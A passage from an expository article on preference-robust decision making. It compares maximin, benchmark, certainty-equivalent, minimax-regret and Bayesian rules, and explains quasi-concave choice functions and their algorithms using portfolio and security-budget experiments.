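- Σ_j λ_ij = π_i for every scenario i,
- Σ_j λ_ij y_j ≤ π_i z_i(x) for every scenario i,
- Σ_i λ_ij = Σ_k D_kj μ_k for every breakpoint j.

The payoffs z_i(x) no longer multiply another unknown. A portfolio's payoff is linear in the amounts invested, so the problem is a linear program if the limits on those amounts are also linear. With 1,000 scenarios and 20 breakpoints, it has 20,000 multipliers λ_ij, a size that modern software can routinely solve.

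The multipliers also have a useful meaning. The λ_ij spread the probability of each scenario over breakpoints whose average is no higher than the actual payoff, so they replace the prospect with one that no risk-averse person would prefer to it. The μ_k combine the assumptions and answers into a proof of the worst-case value. For M after the two answers, the proof is

0.5 + 0.5a ≥ 0.5 + 0.25b ≥ 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.675.

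It uses a ≥ 0.5b with multiplier 0.5 and b ≥ 0.7 with multiplier 0.25. The answer a ≤ 0.5 has multiplier zero, so removing it would not change the worst-case value of M.

If the investor can put a share t of the money into M and the rest into S, the worst-case value is 0.5 + 0.125t before the investor answers the questions and 0.7 − 0.025t afterwards. The program's solution therefore changes from putting all the money into M to putting it all into S.

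### Which function is the worst depends on the normalization

Before the answers, maximin chose the riskier option, which is surprising for a rule meant to be cautious. It did so because of the normalization. With u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1, the lowest concave function is a straight line, which represents someone who cares only about the average payoff. Without any answers, maximin therefore picks the prospect with the highest average payoff, even though the analyst has assumed that the decision maker dislikes risk.

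A different normalization can reverse the choice. If the analyst sets u(0) = 0 and u(50) = 1, S has a utility of 1 under every function. M has a utility of (1 + a)/(2b) in the old values. Before the answers are taken into account, the lowest this can be is 0.75, for someone who gains nothing from payoffs above 50. Maximin therefore picks S. Normalization never changes the preferences that a single function describes, but it can change which function gives the lowest utility.

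The usual objection to maximin is that it gives too much weight to utility functions that are unlikely to be right. Chen, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation*, warn that worst-case decisions may be overconservative when the ambiguity set is large. The example shows that "conservative" here means guarding against low utility numbers, which can lead to taking more or less risk with money, depending on the utility scale.

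### Benchmarks and certainty equivalents

Armbruster and Delage's *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete* gives computable forms of three problems and illustrates them with a portfolio allocation. One is the maximin problem above. The other two compare prospects under one utility function at a time, so the normalization does not affect them.

In the benchmark version, the analyst accepts a decision x only if

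E[u(Z(x))] ≥ E[u(B)] for every u in U,

where Z(x) is the prospect that x produces and B is a benchmark, such as the investor's current portfolio. Among the acceptable decisions, the analyst picks the best by some other measure, perhaps the average payoff. If U contains all increasing concave functions, the condition is second-order stochastic dominance over the benchmark.

Suppose the decision maker holds an asset worth 35 for certain. S is always acceptable because it pays more. M is not acceptable before the answers, because someone who gains nothing from payoffs above 30 would rather keep the 35. The answer a ≤ 0.5 excludes such people, and M then beats 35 for certain under every remaining function. If the aim is to choose the acceptable option with the highest average payoff, the analyst recommends S before the answers and M afterwards, the opposite of what maximin recommends.

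Whether M qualifies depends heavily on the benchmark. In this example, M never qualifies if the benchmark is S, but it qualifies from the start if the benchmark is 20 for certain. The analyst therefore needs a benchmark that is meaningful to the decision maker, and an existing portfolio usually is.

The remaining version maximizes the worst-case certainty equivalent, which is the largest sure amount s for which E[u(Z(x))] ≥ u(s) under every function in U. *Preference Robust Modified Optimized Certainty Equivalent* (2022) traces the idea to the cautious expected utility model of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues. For a given s, the analyst can add s to the breakpoints and use a linear program to check whether any decision meets the condition. If one does, the analyst tries a larger s, and otherwise a smaller one. Testing the midpoint of the remaining range each time narrows a range of 100 to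 about 0.1 in ten checks.

S has a certainty equivalent of 50 under every function in the example. Before the answers, M's worst case is 25, its lowest payoff. If utility rises in a straight line up to 26 and then stays flat, M's certainty equivalent is about 25.5, and it approaches 25 as the turning point moves down toward 25. After the answers, M's worst case is 37.5, which occurs when a = 0.5 and b = 1. The rule therefore picks S before and after the answers.

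So if the analyst knows only that the decision maker is risk averse, the worst-case certainty equivalent of any prospect is its lowest possible payoff. The rule then picks the prospect with the highest guaranteed minimum, whereas maximin on the scale from 0 to 100 picks the one with the highest average, even though both rules guard against the worst function in the same ambiguity set. The certainty equivalent is an amount of money, so a decision maker can understand it without knowing about normalization. But the rule favours sure amounts, because their certainty equivalents are the same under every function. Before the decision maker has answered any questions, it would recommend even 30 for certain over M.

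### Minimax regret

Under minimax regret, the analyst picks the option whose largest regret over all utility functions in the set is smallest. The regret of option x under a function u is the expected utility of the best available option minus the expected utility of x.

Before the answers, S's largest regret against M is 0.625 − 0.5 = 0.125, for someone who cares only about the average payoff. M's largest regret against S is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, for someone with a = 0.5 and b = 1. After the answers, S's largest regret falls to 0.05, at a = 0.5 and b = 0.7, while M's stays at 0.25 because a = 0.5 and b = 1 are still possible. S is therefore the minimax regret choice both before and after the answers.

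| Measure | S before | M before | S after | M after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case expected utility | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.7 | 0.675 |
| Worst-case certainty equivalent | 50 | 25 | 50 | 37.5 |
| Largest regret | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

With u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1, a loss of 0.05 is equivalent to a drop of five percentage points in the probability of getting 100 instead of nothing. The analyst can therefore tell the decision maker that choosing S loses at most that much, whichever of the remaining functions is right. Maximin gives no such guarantee. Before the answers, it selected M, which had a possible loss of 0.25, twice that of S.

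For a finite list of options, the calculation needs only the linear inequalities that the answers supply. *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* (Wang and Boutilier) solves one linear program for each ordered pair of options to find the largest amount by which the first option's utility could fall short of the second's. Twenty options need 380 programs. Solving one for every pair becomes impractical when the options are combinations of many features, such as the configurations of a product. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) avoids listing the combinations by assuming that utility is a sum of terms that each depend on a few features.

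In a small example, Boutilier and colleagues consider five allowed combinations of features, knowing only an upper and a lower bound on each term of the utility function. The largest regrets for the five combinations are 10, 7, 18, 15 and 15, so the second is the minimax choice, and no other allowed combination can be more than 7 units better.

Boutilier and colleagues use regret to measure what a user could lose because the system advising them doesn't know their utility function. This differs from Leonard Savage's use of minimax regret, which he introduced for decisions with unknown probabilities, and from psychological theories in which people choose so as to avoid feeling regret later. Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge that Savage could not offer a "categorical" defence of minimax regret. They report that clients in procurement object to leaving "money on the table", even when the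 odds of doing so are low, and want a guarantee about how much they could leave.

One objection to minimax regret is that an option's regret depends on which alternatives are on the list. Let G be an 80% chance of 100 and otherwise nothing, so its expected utility is 0.8 under every function. Before the decision maker answers any questions, with only M and G on the list, the largest regret of M is 0.8 − 0.625 = 0.175. The largest regret of G is 0.2, because M is worth almost 1 to someone who gains almost nothing from payoffs above 25. Minimax regret therefore picks M. Adding S to the list raises the largest regret of M to 0.25, while that of G stays at 0.2. The rule now picks G, even though S has the largest regret of the three, at 0.3.

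This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding an option nobody chooses should not alter the choice among the others. It also lets whoever draws up the list influence the result. Maximin satisfies the condition because it values each option independently of the others, and it picks G from both lists. The objection is less serious if the list contains everything the decision maker could really do, because the potential loss compared with S is then real and there is good reason to count it. Minimax regret is much less reliable if an adviser can add options at will.

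Minimax regret also depends on the normalization. If the analyst sets u(50) = 1 instead of u(100) = 1, S and M tie before the two answers, each with a largest regret of 0.25. Rescaling changes how much a loss under one possible utility function counts against a loss under another. An analyst who uses either rule should therefore state the two reference outcomes and check whether a different pair changes the recommendation. After the two answers, S is the best choice under both rules and both normalizations.

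### Averaging over the functions

The Bayesian approach accounts for how likely each utility function is, which regret and maximin ignore. The analyst assigns probabilities to the possible functions and picks the option with the highest average expected utility. Since expected utility is linear in the utility function, this gives the same choice as using the average function. If every pair (a, b) in the initial triangle is equally likely, the average function has a ≈ 0.583 and b ≈ 0.833. S then has an expected utility of about 0.83 and M about 0.79. After the answers, the average function has a = 0.45 and b = 0.8, and the expected utilities are 0.8 for S and 0.725 for M.

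Boutilier and colleagues accept this approach when reliable probabilities are available, but argue that they are hard to specify for the utility functions of a wide range of users. Even "equally likely" is a strong assumption, because probabilities that are uniform over a and b are not uniform over, say, certainty equivalents. Boutilier and colleagues add that a good average result does little for a user whose own result is far from the best. Whatever the probabilities, the average loss can't exceed the largest regret, so in the example, choosing S after the answers gives an average loss of at most 0.05.

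*Distributionally Preference Robust Optimization in Multi-Attribute Decision Making* (2022) takes an intermediate approach. It treats the decision maker's preference as random, for instance because it wavers, and uses the worst probability distribution from a set of plausible ones. This becomes the ordinary worst-case rule if the analyst knows nothing about the probabilities, and an average if the analyst knows them exactly. Chen and colleagues propose a single representative function for use when questioning stops early. They compute two extreme functions in the remaining set and choose an estimate between them. A single function is easy to use, but on its own it doesn't show how much the recommendation depends on which function was chosen.

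### Reporting only what the functions agree on

Instead of choosing an option, the analyst can report which conclusions the answers support. Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008), in *Ordinal regression revisited*, do this for options that a decision maker scores on several criteria, such as the investments of the European company. The decision maker compares a few familiar options, and the analyst considers every function that agrees with the comparisons. Each function is a sum of separate increasing functions, one for each criterion. The method then defines two relations between any options A and B:

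- A is necessarily at least as good as B if U(A) ≥ U(B) for every compatible function U.
- A is possibly at least as good as B if U(A) ≥ U(B) for at least one compatible function U.

The necessary relation uses the same unanimity test as the multi-utility theorem of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok. It is transitive but may leave pairs unranked. Before the decision maker has answered any questions, it reduces to plain dominance, in which one option scores at least as high as the other on every criterion. New answers can only add pairs to the necessary relation and remove pairs from the possible one, so the two move closer together.

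To compute necessary and possible preferences between A and B, the analyst minimizes and maximizes U(A) − U(B) over the compatible functions. A is necessarily at least as good as B if the minimum is zero or more, and possibly at least as good if the maximum is zero or more. Greco and colleagues place breakpoints at the scores of the options they compare, so the test does not depend on an approximation between breakpoints.

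These are the same linear programs that give pairwise regret. For S and M, the difference b − 0.5 − 0.5a ranges from −0.125 to 0.25 before the two answers and from −0.05 to 0.25 after them. It can still have either sign, so each option is possibly better, neither is necessarily better, and the two answers are not enough to rank them. If the respondent also preferred 50 for certain to a 75% chance of 100, b would be at least 0.75. The difference could then not be negative, so S would be necessarily at least as good as M.

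The possible relation is not transitive. Before the decision maker answers, an even chance of 0 or 100 is possibly at least as good as S, since someone who cares only about averages finds them equal. S is possibly at least as good as M. But the even chance is never at least as good as M, because M pays 25 in place of 0. Transitivity fails because no single utility function supports both "possible" judgements.

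Greco and colleagues suggest showing the necessary ranking to the decision maker, who can then add comparisons or object to a result. This avoids choosing one function arbitrarily and does not depend on the normalization, but the decision maker may still have to choose among several unranked options. The pairwise relation can even retain an option that nobody would choose. An example is a prospect that pays 50 with probability 0.5, 100 with probability 0.25, 25 with probability 0.24 and nothing otherwise. It is slightly worse than a coin toss between S and M, so every function ranks S or M above it. But after the two answers, some of the remaining functions rank it at least as high as S and others rank it at least as high as M, so neither pairwise comparison rules it out.

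If an option is necessarily at least as good as all the others, its largest regret is zero. As *RIGA* (2023) notes, any option with a minimax regret of zero is optimal for the decision maker, so the choice of rule no longer matters. Regret can also indicate when to stop asking questions.

### When the risk measure is unknown

Banks and regulators often compare prospects by a risk measure ρ instead of a utility function. It assigns each prospect an amount of money, which is higher for riskier prospects. In *Minimizing risk exposure when the choice of a risk measure is ambiguous*, Delage and Li (2015) apply the worst-case approach to an investor whose risk measure is unknown. They choose x to minimize the largest value of ρ(Z(x)) over all risk measures that fit the investor's answers.

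The risk measure must be convex, which means it satisfies three conditions. A prospect that pays at least as much in every scenario has no greater risk. The risk of a mixture of two prospects is at most the same mixture of their risks, so the measure does not penalize diversification. Adding a sure amount c lowers the risk by exactly c (translation invariance). With ρ(0) = 0, the risk of a prospect is the smallest amount of cash that would make it acceptable, meaning no riskier than having nothing at stake. Because risk is measured in money, the analyst cannot change the result by rescaling the risk measure.

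Suppose there are two equally likely scenarios, and the investor accepts a bet that gains 100 in scenario 1 and loses 25 in scenario 2, written (100, −25). How risky could (50, −15) be? Without the answer, the worst case is its largest loss, 15. With the answer, the analyst can use convexity, which makes any fraction θ of the accepted bet acceptable too. The worst-case risk is the smallest t for which

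50 + t ≥ 100θ and −15 + t ≥ −25θ, for some θ between 0 and 1.

The solution is θ = 0.52 and t = 2. Adding 2 in cash makes the bet at least as good as 52% of the accepted bet in both scenarios, so one answer reduces the worst-case risk from 15 to 2. Delage and Li prove that this reasoning gives the exact worst case. The set of acceptable prospects must contain every prospect that the answers and the convexity conditions imply is acceptable, and under the worst risk measure it contains no others.

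Two optional assumptions extend the set of acceptable bets. Law invariance means that only the probabilities of the payoffs matter, not the scenarios in which they occur. It makes (−25, 100) acceptable, which reduces the worst-case risk of (−15, 50) from 15 to 2. Scale invariance means that a bet acceptable at one size is acceptable at any size. It reduces the worst-case risk of (200, −50) from 25 to 0, because that bet is twice the accepted one. Many people would take a small bet but refuse the same bet at a hundred times the size, so scale invariance is much harder to defend than law invariance for an individual investor.

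When the answers compare two risky prospects, Delage and Li use two optimization problems. The first gives the worst-case risk of every prospect in the questionnaire, and the second uses these values to find the best decision. The analyst solves the first once, after the interview, and solves only the second again when market data change.

Delage and Li tested the method on a simulated investor in 5,000 runs with data on 335 companies in the S&P 500 index. For each run, they drew four stocks and a week between 2004 and 2013 at random, and treated the latest 13 weekly returns as equally likely scenarios. The investor's true risk measure weighted the expected loss by 0.9 and the average loss in the worst 20% of cases by 0.1. The adviser did not know this formula, but the investor stated certainty equivalents for up to 500 random prospects, which they built from returns between 1994 and 2003.

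With law invariance, the certainty equivalents of about ten prospects were enough to approximate the investor's attitude to risk fairly accurately. Without it, the investor would have had to answer an impractical number of questions. When Delage and Li measured the portfolios by their returns in the following week, the robust methods approached the best achievable result with fewer answers. Delage and Li suggest that knowing the risk measure exactly helps less here because the 13 past weeks predict the next week imperfectly. The robust portfolios also had smaller losses in bad weeks than the portfolio that was optimal for the investor's true risk measure, but they were more conservative than the investor wanted.

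The test favours the method because the simulated investor gave exact certainty equivalents without errors, and a certainty equivalent contains more information than a choice between two prospects. The investor's risk measure also satisfied law and scale invariance by construction, so assuming these properties could not rule out the true measure. Such assumptions can save hundreds of questions, but they might be wrong for a real investor.

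The approach assumes translation invariance instead of the independence axiom, which many people's choices violate. Under translation invariance, the investor's choice between two prospects must stay the same when both increase by the same sure amount. Someone who refuses an even chance of losing 50 or gaining 100 when poor, but would accept it after inheriting a fortune, violates this condition.

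## Dropping expected utility: quasi-concave choice functions

### The Allais choices

The best-known choices that violate the independence axiom come from the French economist Maurice Allais, who presented them to other economists in 1952.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

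Many people take A in the first choice and B in the second, at least when the payoffs are hypothetical or small. No utility function fits both answers. Let u(0) = 0 and u($5 million) = 1, and write m for u($1 million). Preferring A in the first choice means m > 0.89m + 0.10, so m is more than 10/11. Preferring B in the second means 0.10 > 0.11m, so m is less than 10/11.

An analyst who writes both answers with ≥, as is usual, may not notice the conflict. Both inequalities hold when m is exactly 10/11, so the ambiguity set keeps only the functions with that value. No utility function describes the respondent, yet the analyst seems to have measured m very precisely.

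The conflict arises because in each choice A and B share an 89% chance of the same outcome, which is $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Independence requires the person to ignore this shared part, and what remains is the same in both choices. Allais thought it reasonable to take the shared part into account. Someone who takes B in the first choice risks getting nothing after turning down a guaranteed $1 million, whereas in the second choice they will probably get nothing either way.

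If the respondent wants to change an answer after seeing this argument, the analyst can treat the original answer as a mistake and keep expected utility. Otherwise, the analyst needs a wider class of choice functions. One function that fits both answers is the average of a prospect's lowest payoff and its mean payoff. In millions of dollars, it values A at 1 and B at 0.695 in the first choice, and A at 0.055 and B at 0.25 in the second.

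### A taste for diversification

Wu and colleagues replace expected utility with a much weaker assumption, quasi-concavity. A choice function φ is quasi-concave if, for all prospects X and Y and every λ between 0 and 1,

φ(λX + (1 − λ)Y) ≥ min{φ(X), φ(Y)}.

The mixture λX + (1 − λ)Y combines payoffs scenario by scenario, as when an investor divides money between two assets. Suppose there are two equally likely scenarios, and let (100, 0) denote a prospect that pays 100 in the first and nothing in the second. An equal mixture of (100, 0) and (0, 100) pays 50 for certain, whereas choosing between them by coin toss gives an even chance of 0 or 100. Quasi-concavity requires the mixture to be at least as good as the worse of X and Y, so diversifying never leaves the person with something worse than both.

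Concavity is a stronger condition:

φ(λX + (1 − λ)Y) ≥ λφ(X) + (1 − λ)φ(Y).

The University of Toronto's *3.4 Quasiconcavity and quasiconvexity* explains quasi-concavity with a map of a mountain. If the area inside every contour line is convex, the mountain's height is a quasi-concave function of position. A dome, a cone and a pinched cone can all have circular contours that differ only in their spacing. Concavity depends on this spacing as well as on the contours' shape. But preferences determine the contours and not their spacing, because any rescaling of φ that keeps the order of its values describes the same preferences.

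The four amounts of money show the difference. Take a risk-averse person with u(25) = 1/3 and u(50) = 2/3, whose utility is linear from 0 to 50 and from 50 to 100. This person's certainty equivalent is 37.5 for (100, 0) and 75 for (100, 50). An equal mixture of the two is (100, 25), which is M, the even chance of 25 or 100. A concave certainty equivalent would be at least 56.25 for M, halfway between the other two, but this person's is only 50. The person's expected utility is concave and ranks all prospects in the same order, so the failure of concavity comes from the choice of scale and is not evidence about the person's attitude to risk.

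For the risk measures that Delage and Li studied, quasi-concavity and concavity are equivalent. These measures are translation invariant, so the analyst can add a sure amount to the worse of two prospects until they are equally good, apply quasi-concavity, and then subtract the amount again, which gives the inequality for concavity. Quasi-concavity is therefore more general than concavity only when translation invariance fails, as it does for someone who would accept a bet when rich but not when poor.

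Wu and colleagues also cite the Allais choices as a reason to use quasi-concave functions. This argument is weaker. The Allais choices are a reason to drop independence, but Delage and Li's convex risk measures can accommodate them too. For example, the average of the lowest payoff and the mean payoff is concave and translation invariant, and it fits the Allais choices.

Quasi-concavity also excludes some people. For the person with a debt of about 50, u(25) = 0.3 and u(50) = 0.75, so (50, 0) and (0, 50) each have an expected utility of 0.375, but their equal mixture, 25 for certain, has only 0.3. Quasi-concavity also excludes anyone with an S-shaped utility function, who seeks risk over losses. Wu and colleagues compare their worst-case function with aspirational measures, a class of choice functions that David Brown, Enrico De Giorgi and Melvyn Sim introduced in 2012. They note that aspirational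 measures can favour concentration for some prospects, whereas their own function never does.

With several attributes, the assumption also covers trade-offs between them. Wu and colleagues suggest that a customer who is satisfied with two phones should be satisfied with any phone in between. This is plausible for price and battery life, but less so for attributes that work only in certain combinations.

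### Why the ambiguity set is no longer convex

The average of two quasi-concave functions need not be quasi-concave. Suppose one function is (x₁/100)² and the other is (x₂/100)², where x₁ and x₂ are the nonnegative payoffs in scenarios 1 and 2. Each function is quasi-concave because it increases with the payoff in one scenario, and a mixture's payoff in that scenario is never below the lower of the two original payoffs. But the functions' average is 0.5 at both (100, 0) and (0, 100) and only 0.25 at their equal mixture, (50, 50).

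The ambiguity set is therefore no longer convex, so the analyst cannot describe it with a single list of linear inequalities. *Preference elicitation and robust optimization with multi-attribute quasi-concave choice functions* (Haskell, Huang and Xu, 2018) adds yes-or-no variables to handle this, but the problem then takes much longer to solve as the number of answers grows. Wu and colleagues later solved it using only linear programs.

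### The robust choice function

Wu and colleagues describe a prospect by its payoffs in T scenarios. If there are N attributes, the description is a list of T × N numbers, and the method works in the same way for one attribute or many. The ambiguity set contains every choice function φ that meets these conditions:

- φ never falls when a payoff rises.
- φ is quasi-concave.
- φ gives the value 0 to a reference prospect W₀ that is at least as good as every prospect in the questionnaire.
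- If no payoff changes by more than 1, φ changes by at most C.
- φ(W_k) ≥ φ(Y_k) for each of the K answers, where the respondent preferred W_k to Y_k.

The robust choice function ψ gives each prospect X the lowest value of φ(X) over all φ in this set. For a group, one can read this value as the rating of the least satisfied member. The analyst doesn't need to know C, because changing it alters the values of ψ but not how ψ ranks prospects.

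The position of W₀ matters more. A constant function satisfies every condition, including those from the answers, because they use ≥. If W₀ were the worst prospect, the constant function would give every better prospect a worst-case value of 0, so ψ could not rank them. If W₀ is an existing portfolio, the method becomes a benchmark test like Armbruster and Delage's. Acceptable prospects then have a worst-case value of 0, and all others have a negative one.

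In the running example, let C = 1 and let W₀ be (100, 100), and give W₀ the value 100 instead of 0 so that ψ can be read as an amount of money. Before the respondent answers any questions, the worst-case value of a prospect that never pays more than 100 is its lowest payoff. The respondent then says they prefer an even chance of 0 or 100 to 25 for certain, so φ(100, 0) ≥ φ(25, 25). This raises the worst-case value of (100, 0) from 0 to 25.

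The answer also affects prospects that were not in the question. The prospect (55, 15) mixes 40% of (100, 0) with 60% of (25, 25). Both of these are worth at least 25, so by quasi-concavity the mixture is too, and its worst-case value rises from 15 to 25.

The worst-case value of M, or (100, 25), stays at 25 after the answer. M is a mixture of three parts (100, 0), worth at least 25, to one part (100, 100), worth 100. Concavity would therefore put M at 43.75 or more, but quasi-concavity guarantees only that M is worth at least the lower of the two values. The function max(25, x₂), where x₂ is the payoff in scenario 2, fits all the assumptions and the answer, and gives M exactly 25. It describes an unusual person who ignores scenario 1 and doesn't care about differences below 25 in scenario 2.

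### Kinked majorants

The function max(25, x₂) has the shape that the method uses throughout: flat up to some level and then rising in a straight line. Wu and colleagues call such a function a kinked majorant, and Haskell and colleagues call it a "hockey stick". A kinked majorant of φ at X has the form

h(Y) = φ(X) + max{⟨s, Y − X⟩, 0},

where ⟨s, Y − X⟩ multiplies each difference in payoff by a nonnegative weight and adds the results. It equals φ at X and is at least as high as φ everywhere else. For a concave function, a straight line or plane can do this job. A quasi-concave function may need the flat part, because a plane that stays above the better prospects may fall below some of the worse ones.

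The analyst needs to consider only the J = 2K + 1 prospects in the questionnaire, counting W₀. The unknowns are a value v_θ and a list of weights s_θ for each prospect θ. Every pair of prospects θ and θ′ must satisfy

v_θ + max{⟨s_θ, θ′ − θ⟩, 0} ≥ v_θ′.

This condition requires either that θ′ is worth no more than θ or that it lies far enough up the slope of the majorant at θ. The other constraints are linear: the weights for each prospect add up to at most C, the value of W₀ is 0, and the preferred prospect in each answer has at least as high a value as the other.

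Wu and colleagues split the calculation into two problems. The value problem is to find the lowest possible values of all the prospects in the questionnaire. These values do not depend on the decision, so the analyst solves this problem once. The interpolation problem is to find the lowest value that a kinked majorant can give a new prospect while staying at or above the known values. In the example, the value problem gives 25 to (100, 0), and the interpolation problem gives 25 to M.

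### Solving the value problem by sorting

The value problem is the hard part because it contains an either-or condition for every ordered pair of prospects. With 70 answers, there are 141 prospects and almost 20,000 conditions. In the worst case, the number of combinations a general solver may have to try grows exponentially with the number of conditions.

The sorting algorithm avoids this by finding the values in order, from highest to lowest. The flat part of a prospect's majorant already covers every prospect with a lower value, so the analyst can ignore those while working out its value. The steps are as follows:

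1. Put W₀ at the top of the list.
2. For each prospect not yet on the list, solve a linear program for the lowest value it could have, given the values already on the list. If the respondent preferred it to a prospect on the list, it takes that prospect's value.
3. If a program returns more than the last value on the list, replace the result with that last value.
4. Add the prospect with the highest result to the list, and repeat from step 2.

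In the example, the list starts with (100, 100), which has value 100. The linear programs give 25 for (25, 25) and 0 for (100, 0), so (25, 25) comes next. The respondent preferred (100, 0) to (25, 25), so the value of (100, 0) must be at least 25. It is also at most 25, because (100, 0) comes later in the order, so it equals 25.

The number of linear programs is at most proportional to J². For 70 answers it is at most 9,870, and each is easy to solve.

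### Finding the best decision

The acceptance set at level v contains every prospect with a worst-case value of at least v. At level 25 in the example, it contains (25, 25), (100, 0), all their mixtures, and any prospect that pays at least as much as one of these in both scenarios. The set at level 20 is built the same way, except that the analyst can first subtract 5 from both payoffs of each mixture, because a loss of 5 in every scenario lowers the value by at most 5. At level 50, the decision maker's answer has no effect because it guarantees only that (100, 0) is worth at least 25, so a prospect must pay at least 50 in both scenarios to be in the set.

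Each acceptance set is a polyhedron. If the feasible decisions form a convex set and payoffs are concave in the decision, the analyst can check whether any decision reaches a given level by solving a convex problem. Wu and colleagues use binary search on the sorted list of values, as in the search for the best worst-case certainty equivalent. The number of checks grows with the logarithm of J, so 70 answers require about eight checks. A final convex optimization then gives the exact solution.

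Convex problems are enough because, as Haskell and colleagues prove, every choice function of this kind corresponds to a family of convex risk measures, one for each level of satisfaction. The value of a prospect is the highest level at which its risk is acceptable. Each level has its own set of acceptable prospects, whereas Delage and Li's method uses a single set. The sets can differ in shape, which allows a person's attitude to risk to change with wealth.

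*Robust Data-Driven Quasiconcave Optimization* (Wu, Haskell and colleagues, 2025) studies a related problem in which the analyst has a finite sample of data about an unknown quasi-concave objective.

### Why law invariance makes answers go further

The assumptions so far do not require the respondent to treat (100, 0) and (0, 100) alike, even when the two scenarios are equally likely. After the respondent's answer, (55, 15) has a worst-case value of 25, but (15, 55) still has a worst-case value of only 15. Law invariance, which makes an option's value depend only on its payoffs and their probabilities, raises the worst-case value of (15, 55) to 25 as well.

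The gain from law invariance is much larger with more scenarios. A prospect with different payoffs in 20 equally likely scenarios has about 2.4 quintillion rearrangements, and an answer about one applies to all. Listing them would be impossible, so Wu and colleagues adapt a method from Delage and Li that replaces the list with a manageable number of linear constraints. The sorting algorithm and the binary search then work as before.

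For lotteries with stated probabilities, law invariance is usually a safe assumption. It is less safe when the scenarios affect the decision maker in other ways. A company with a factory on a flood plain may prefer a payment in a flood year to an equally likely payment in a dry year.

### A homeland security budget

Haskell and colleagues applied their 2018 method to dividing $400 million among ten American cities for protection against terrorist attacks. They measured damage by four attributes, all converted into millions of dollars: property losses, deaths, air departures and bridge traffic. Each of the 40 combinations of city and attribute had to receive at least $1 million, and spending on each had diminishing returns. Losses could be at a reduced, standard or increased level.

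Haskell and colleagues used a formula to simulate the preferences of the Department of Homeland Security. They applied it to five comparisons between prospects with randomly generated losses of up to $1 billion for each attribute. They then ran 1,000 simulations to compare the robust plan with a risk-neutral plan, which minimizes the expected loss left uncovered by the budget.

| Result | Risk-neutral plan | Robust plan |
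|---|---|---|
| Mean loss ($ million) | 112.1 | 116.2 |
| Variance of loss | 1,404 | 1,083 |
| Mean loss in the worst 10% of cases ($ million) | 177.3 | 174.3 |
| Mean loss in the worst 5% of cases ($ million) | 183.8 | 180.9 |

The robust plan has a mean loss almost 4% higher, but its variance is 23% lower and its losses in the worst cases are slightly smaller. The two plans are almost identical except that the robust plan moves about $16.4 million from bridge traffic in Seattle to property in New York.

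Haskell and colleagues also report that the robust plan second-order stochastically dominates the risk-neutral one. That can't be right if the robust plan has a higher mean loss, because someone who cares only about the average would choose the risk-neutral plan.

The department's answers also probably had little effect on the result. In a separate test, Haskell and colleagues repeated the calculation with twenty different sets of questions. With one, three or five comparisons per set, the budget was practically the same for every set. The move from Seattle to New York therefore seems to come mostly from the assumptions and the worst-case rule. With ten comparisons the budgets varied noticeably, and with 25 or 50 they were again almost the same.

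Another test measured how well the method predicted the simulated department's choices in 20 new pairs. The robust choice function put 7 of the 20 pairs in the wrong order after one comparison and 2 after 100. Random guessing would get about 10 wrong. The improvement was slow and uneven, with 7 errors after five comparisons, 2 after 35, and 4 after 40. With only 20 test pairs, differences of one or two errors mean little.

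The 2018 method was also slow. Finding the best budget took 118 seconds with one comparison, 460 seconds with six, and 6,914 seconds (almost two hours) with ten. The time quadrupled between eight comparisons and ten, although Haskell and colleagues describe the growth as graceful.

### Portfolios and capital allocation

Wu and colleagues tested the sorting algorithm on two problems. In the first, an investor builds a portfolio from 20 assets drawn from a pool of 212, mostly exchange-traded funds. The 40 scenarios came from returns between 2006 and 2016. In the second, a financial institution divides a fixed amount of capital among its units after seeing which scenario has occurred. Each unit's revenue is a separate attribute, and the timing tests used 20 units and 20 scenarios. The table compares the sorting algorithm's average time on the value problem with that of Gurobi, a commercial solver,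 using binary variables.

| Problem | Comparisons | Sorting algorithm (seconds) | Gurobi (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio | 10 | 1.1 | 0.65 |
| Portfolio | 50 | 143 | 81 |
| Portfolio | 70 | 379 | 500 |
| Capital allocation | 10 | 13 | 6 |
| Capital allocation | 40 | 816 | 5,343 |
| Capital allocation | 50 | 1,570 | 32,022 |

The commercial solver is faster for short questionnaires. In the portfolio problem, the sorting algorithm becomes faster only at about 60 comparisons, and few people would answer that many questions. The algorithm helps much more in the capital allocation problem, where 50 comparisons took 26 minutes instead of almost nine hours.

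Law invariance increases the computation time. With 20 units and 20 scenarios, the sorting algorithm took 53 seconds for 10 comparisons but almost eight hours for 80. The time grows much faster than the number of linear programs because each program also gets larger. Adding attributes has a smaller effect. With 10 comparisons and 20 scenarios, going from 20 attributes to 200 raised the time from 52 seconds to 481. Once the value problem is solved, finding the best decision takes less than five seconds on average, even with 80 comparisons.

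To measure decision quality, Wu and colleagues simulated an investor who was risk averse over gains and risk neutral over losses. In an example with five assets, the investor's true best choice was to put everything into one of them. With law invariance, the method found this portfolio after a little more than five comparisons. Without it, the method took more than 20 comparisons to settle on a slightly worse portfolio. In 500 runs with 20 assets each, the law-invariant version came close to the best achievable result after about ten comparisons.

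The capital allocation results followed the same pattern but improved more slowly. Wu and colleagues suggest that law invariance carries information from one scenario to another but not from one attribute to another. A respondent's answers about one unit's revenue give little information about how much the respondent values another unit.

### The simulated decision makers follow expected utility

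In all these experiments, the simulated decision maker ranks prospects by a certainty equivalent. If there are several attributes, it first adds them up with fixed weights. The simulated department, investor and institution therefore order prospects exactly as expected utility does, like the customer in the mobile phone example. They satisfy the independence axiom, so none would make the Allais choices.

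The experiments therefore show that a very broad ambiguity set can lead to good decisions for someone who follows expected utility, but not how the method performs for people who don't, whom it was designed to include. The simulated decision makers also satisfy law invariance, and Wu and colleagues suggest this is why the law-invariant version did better.

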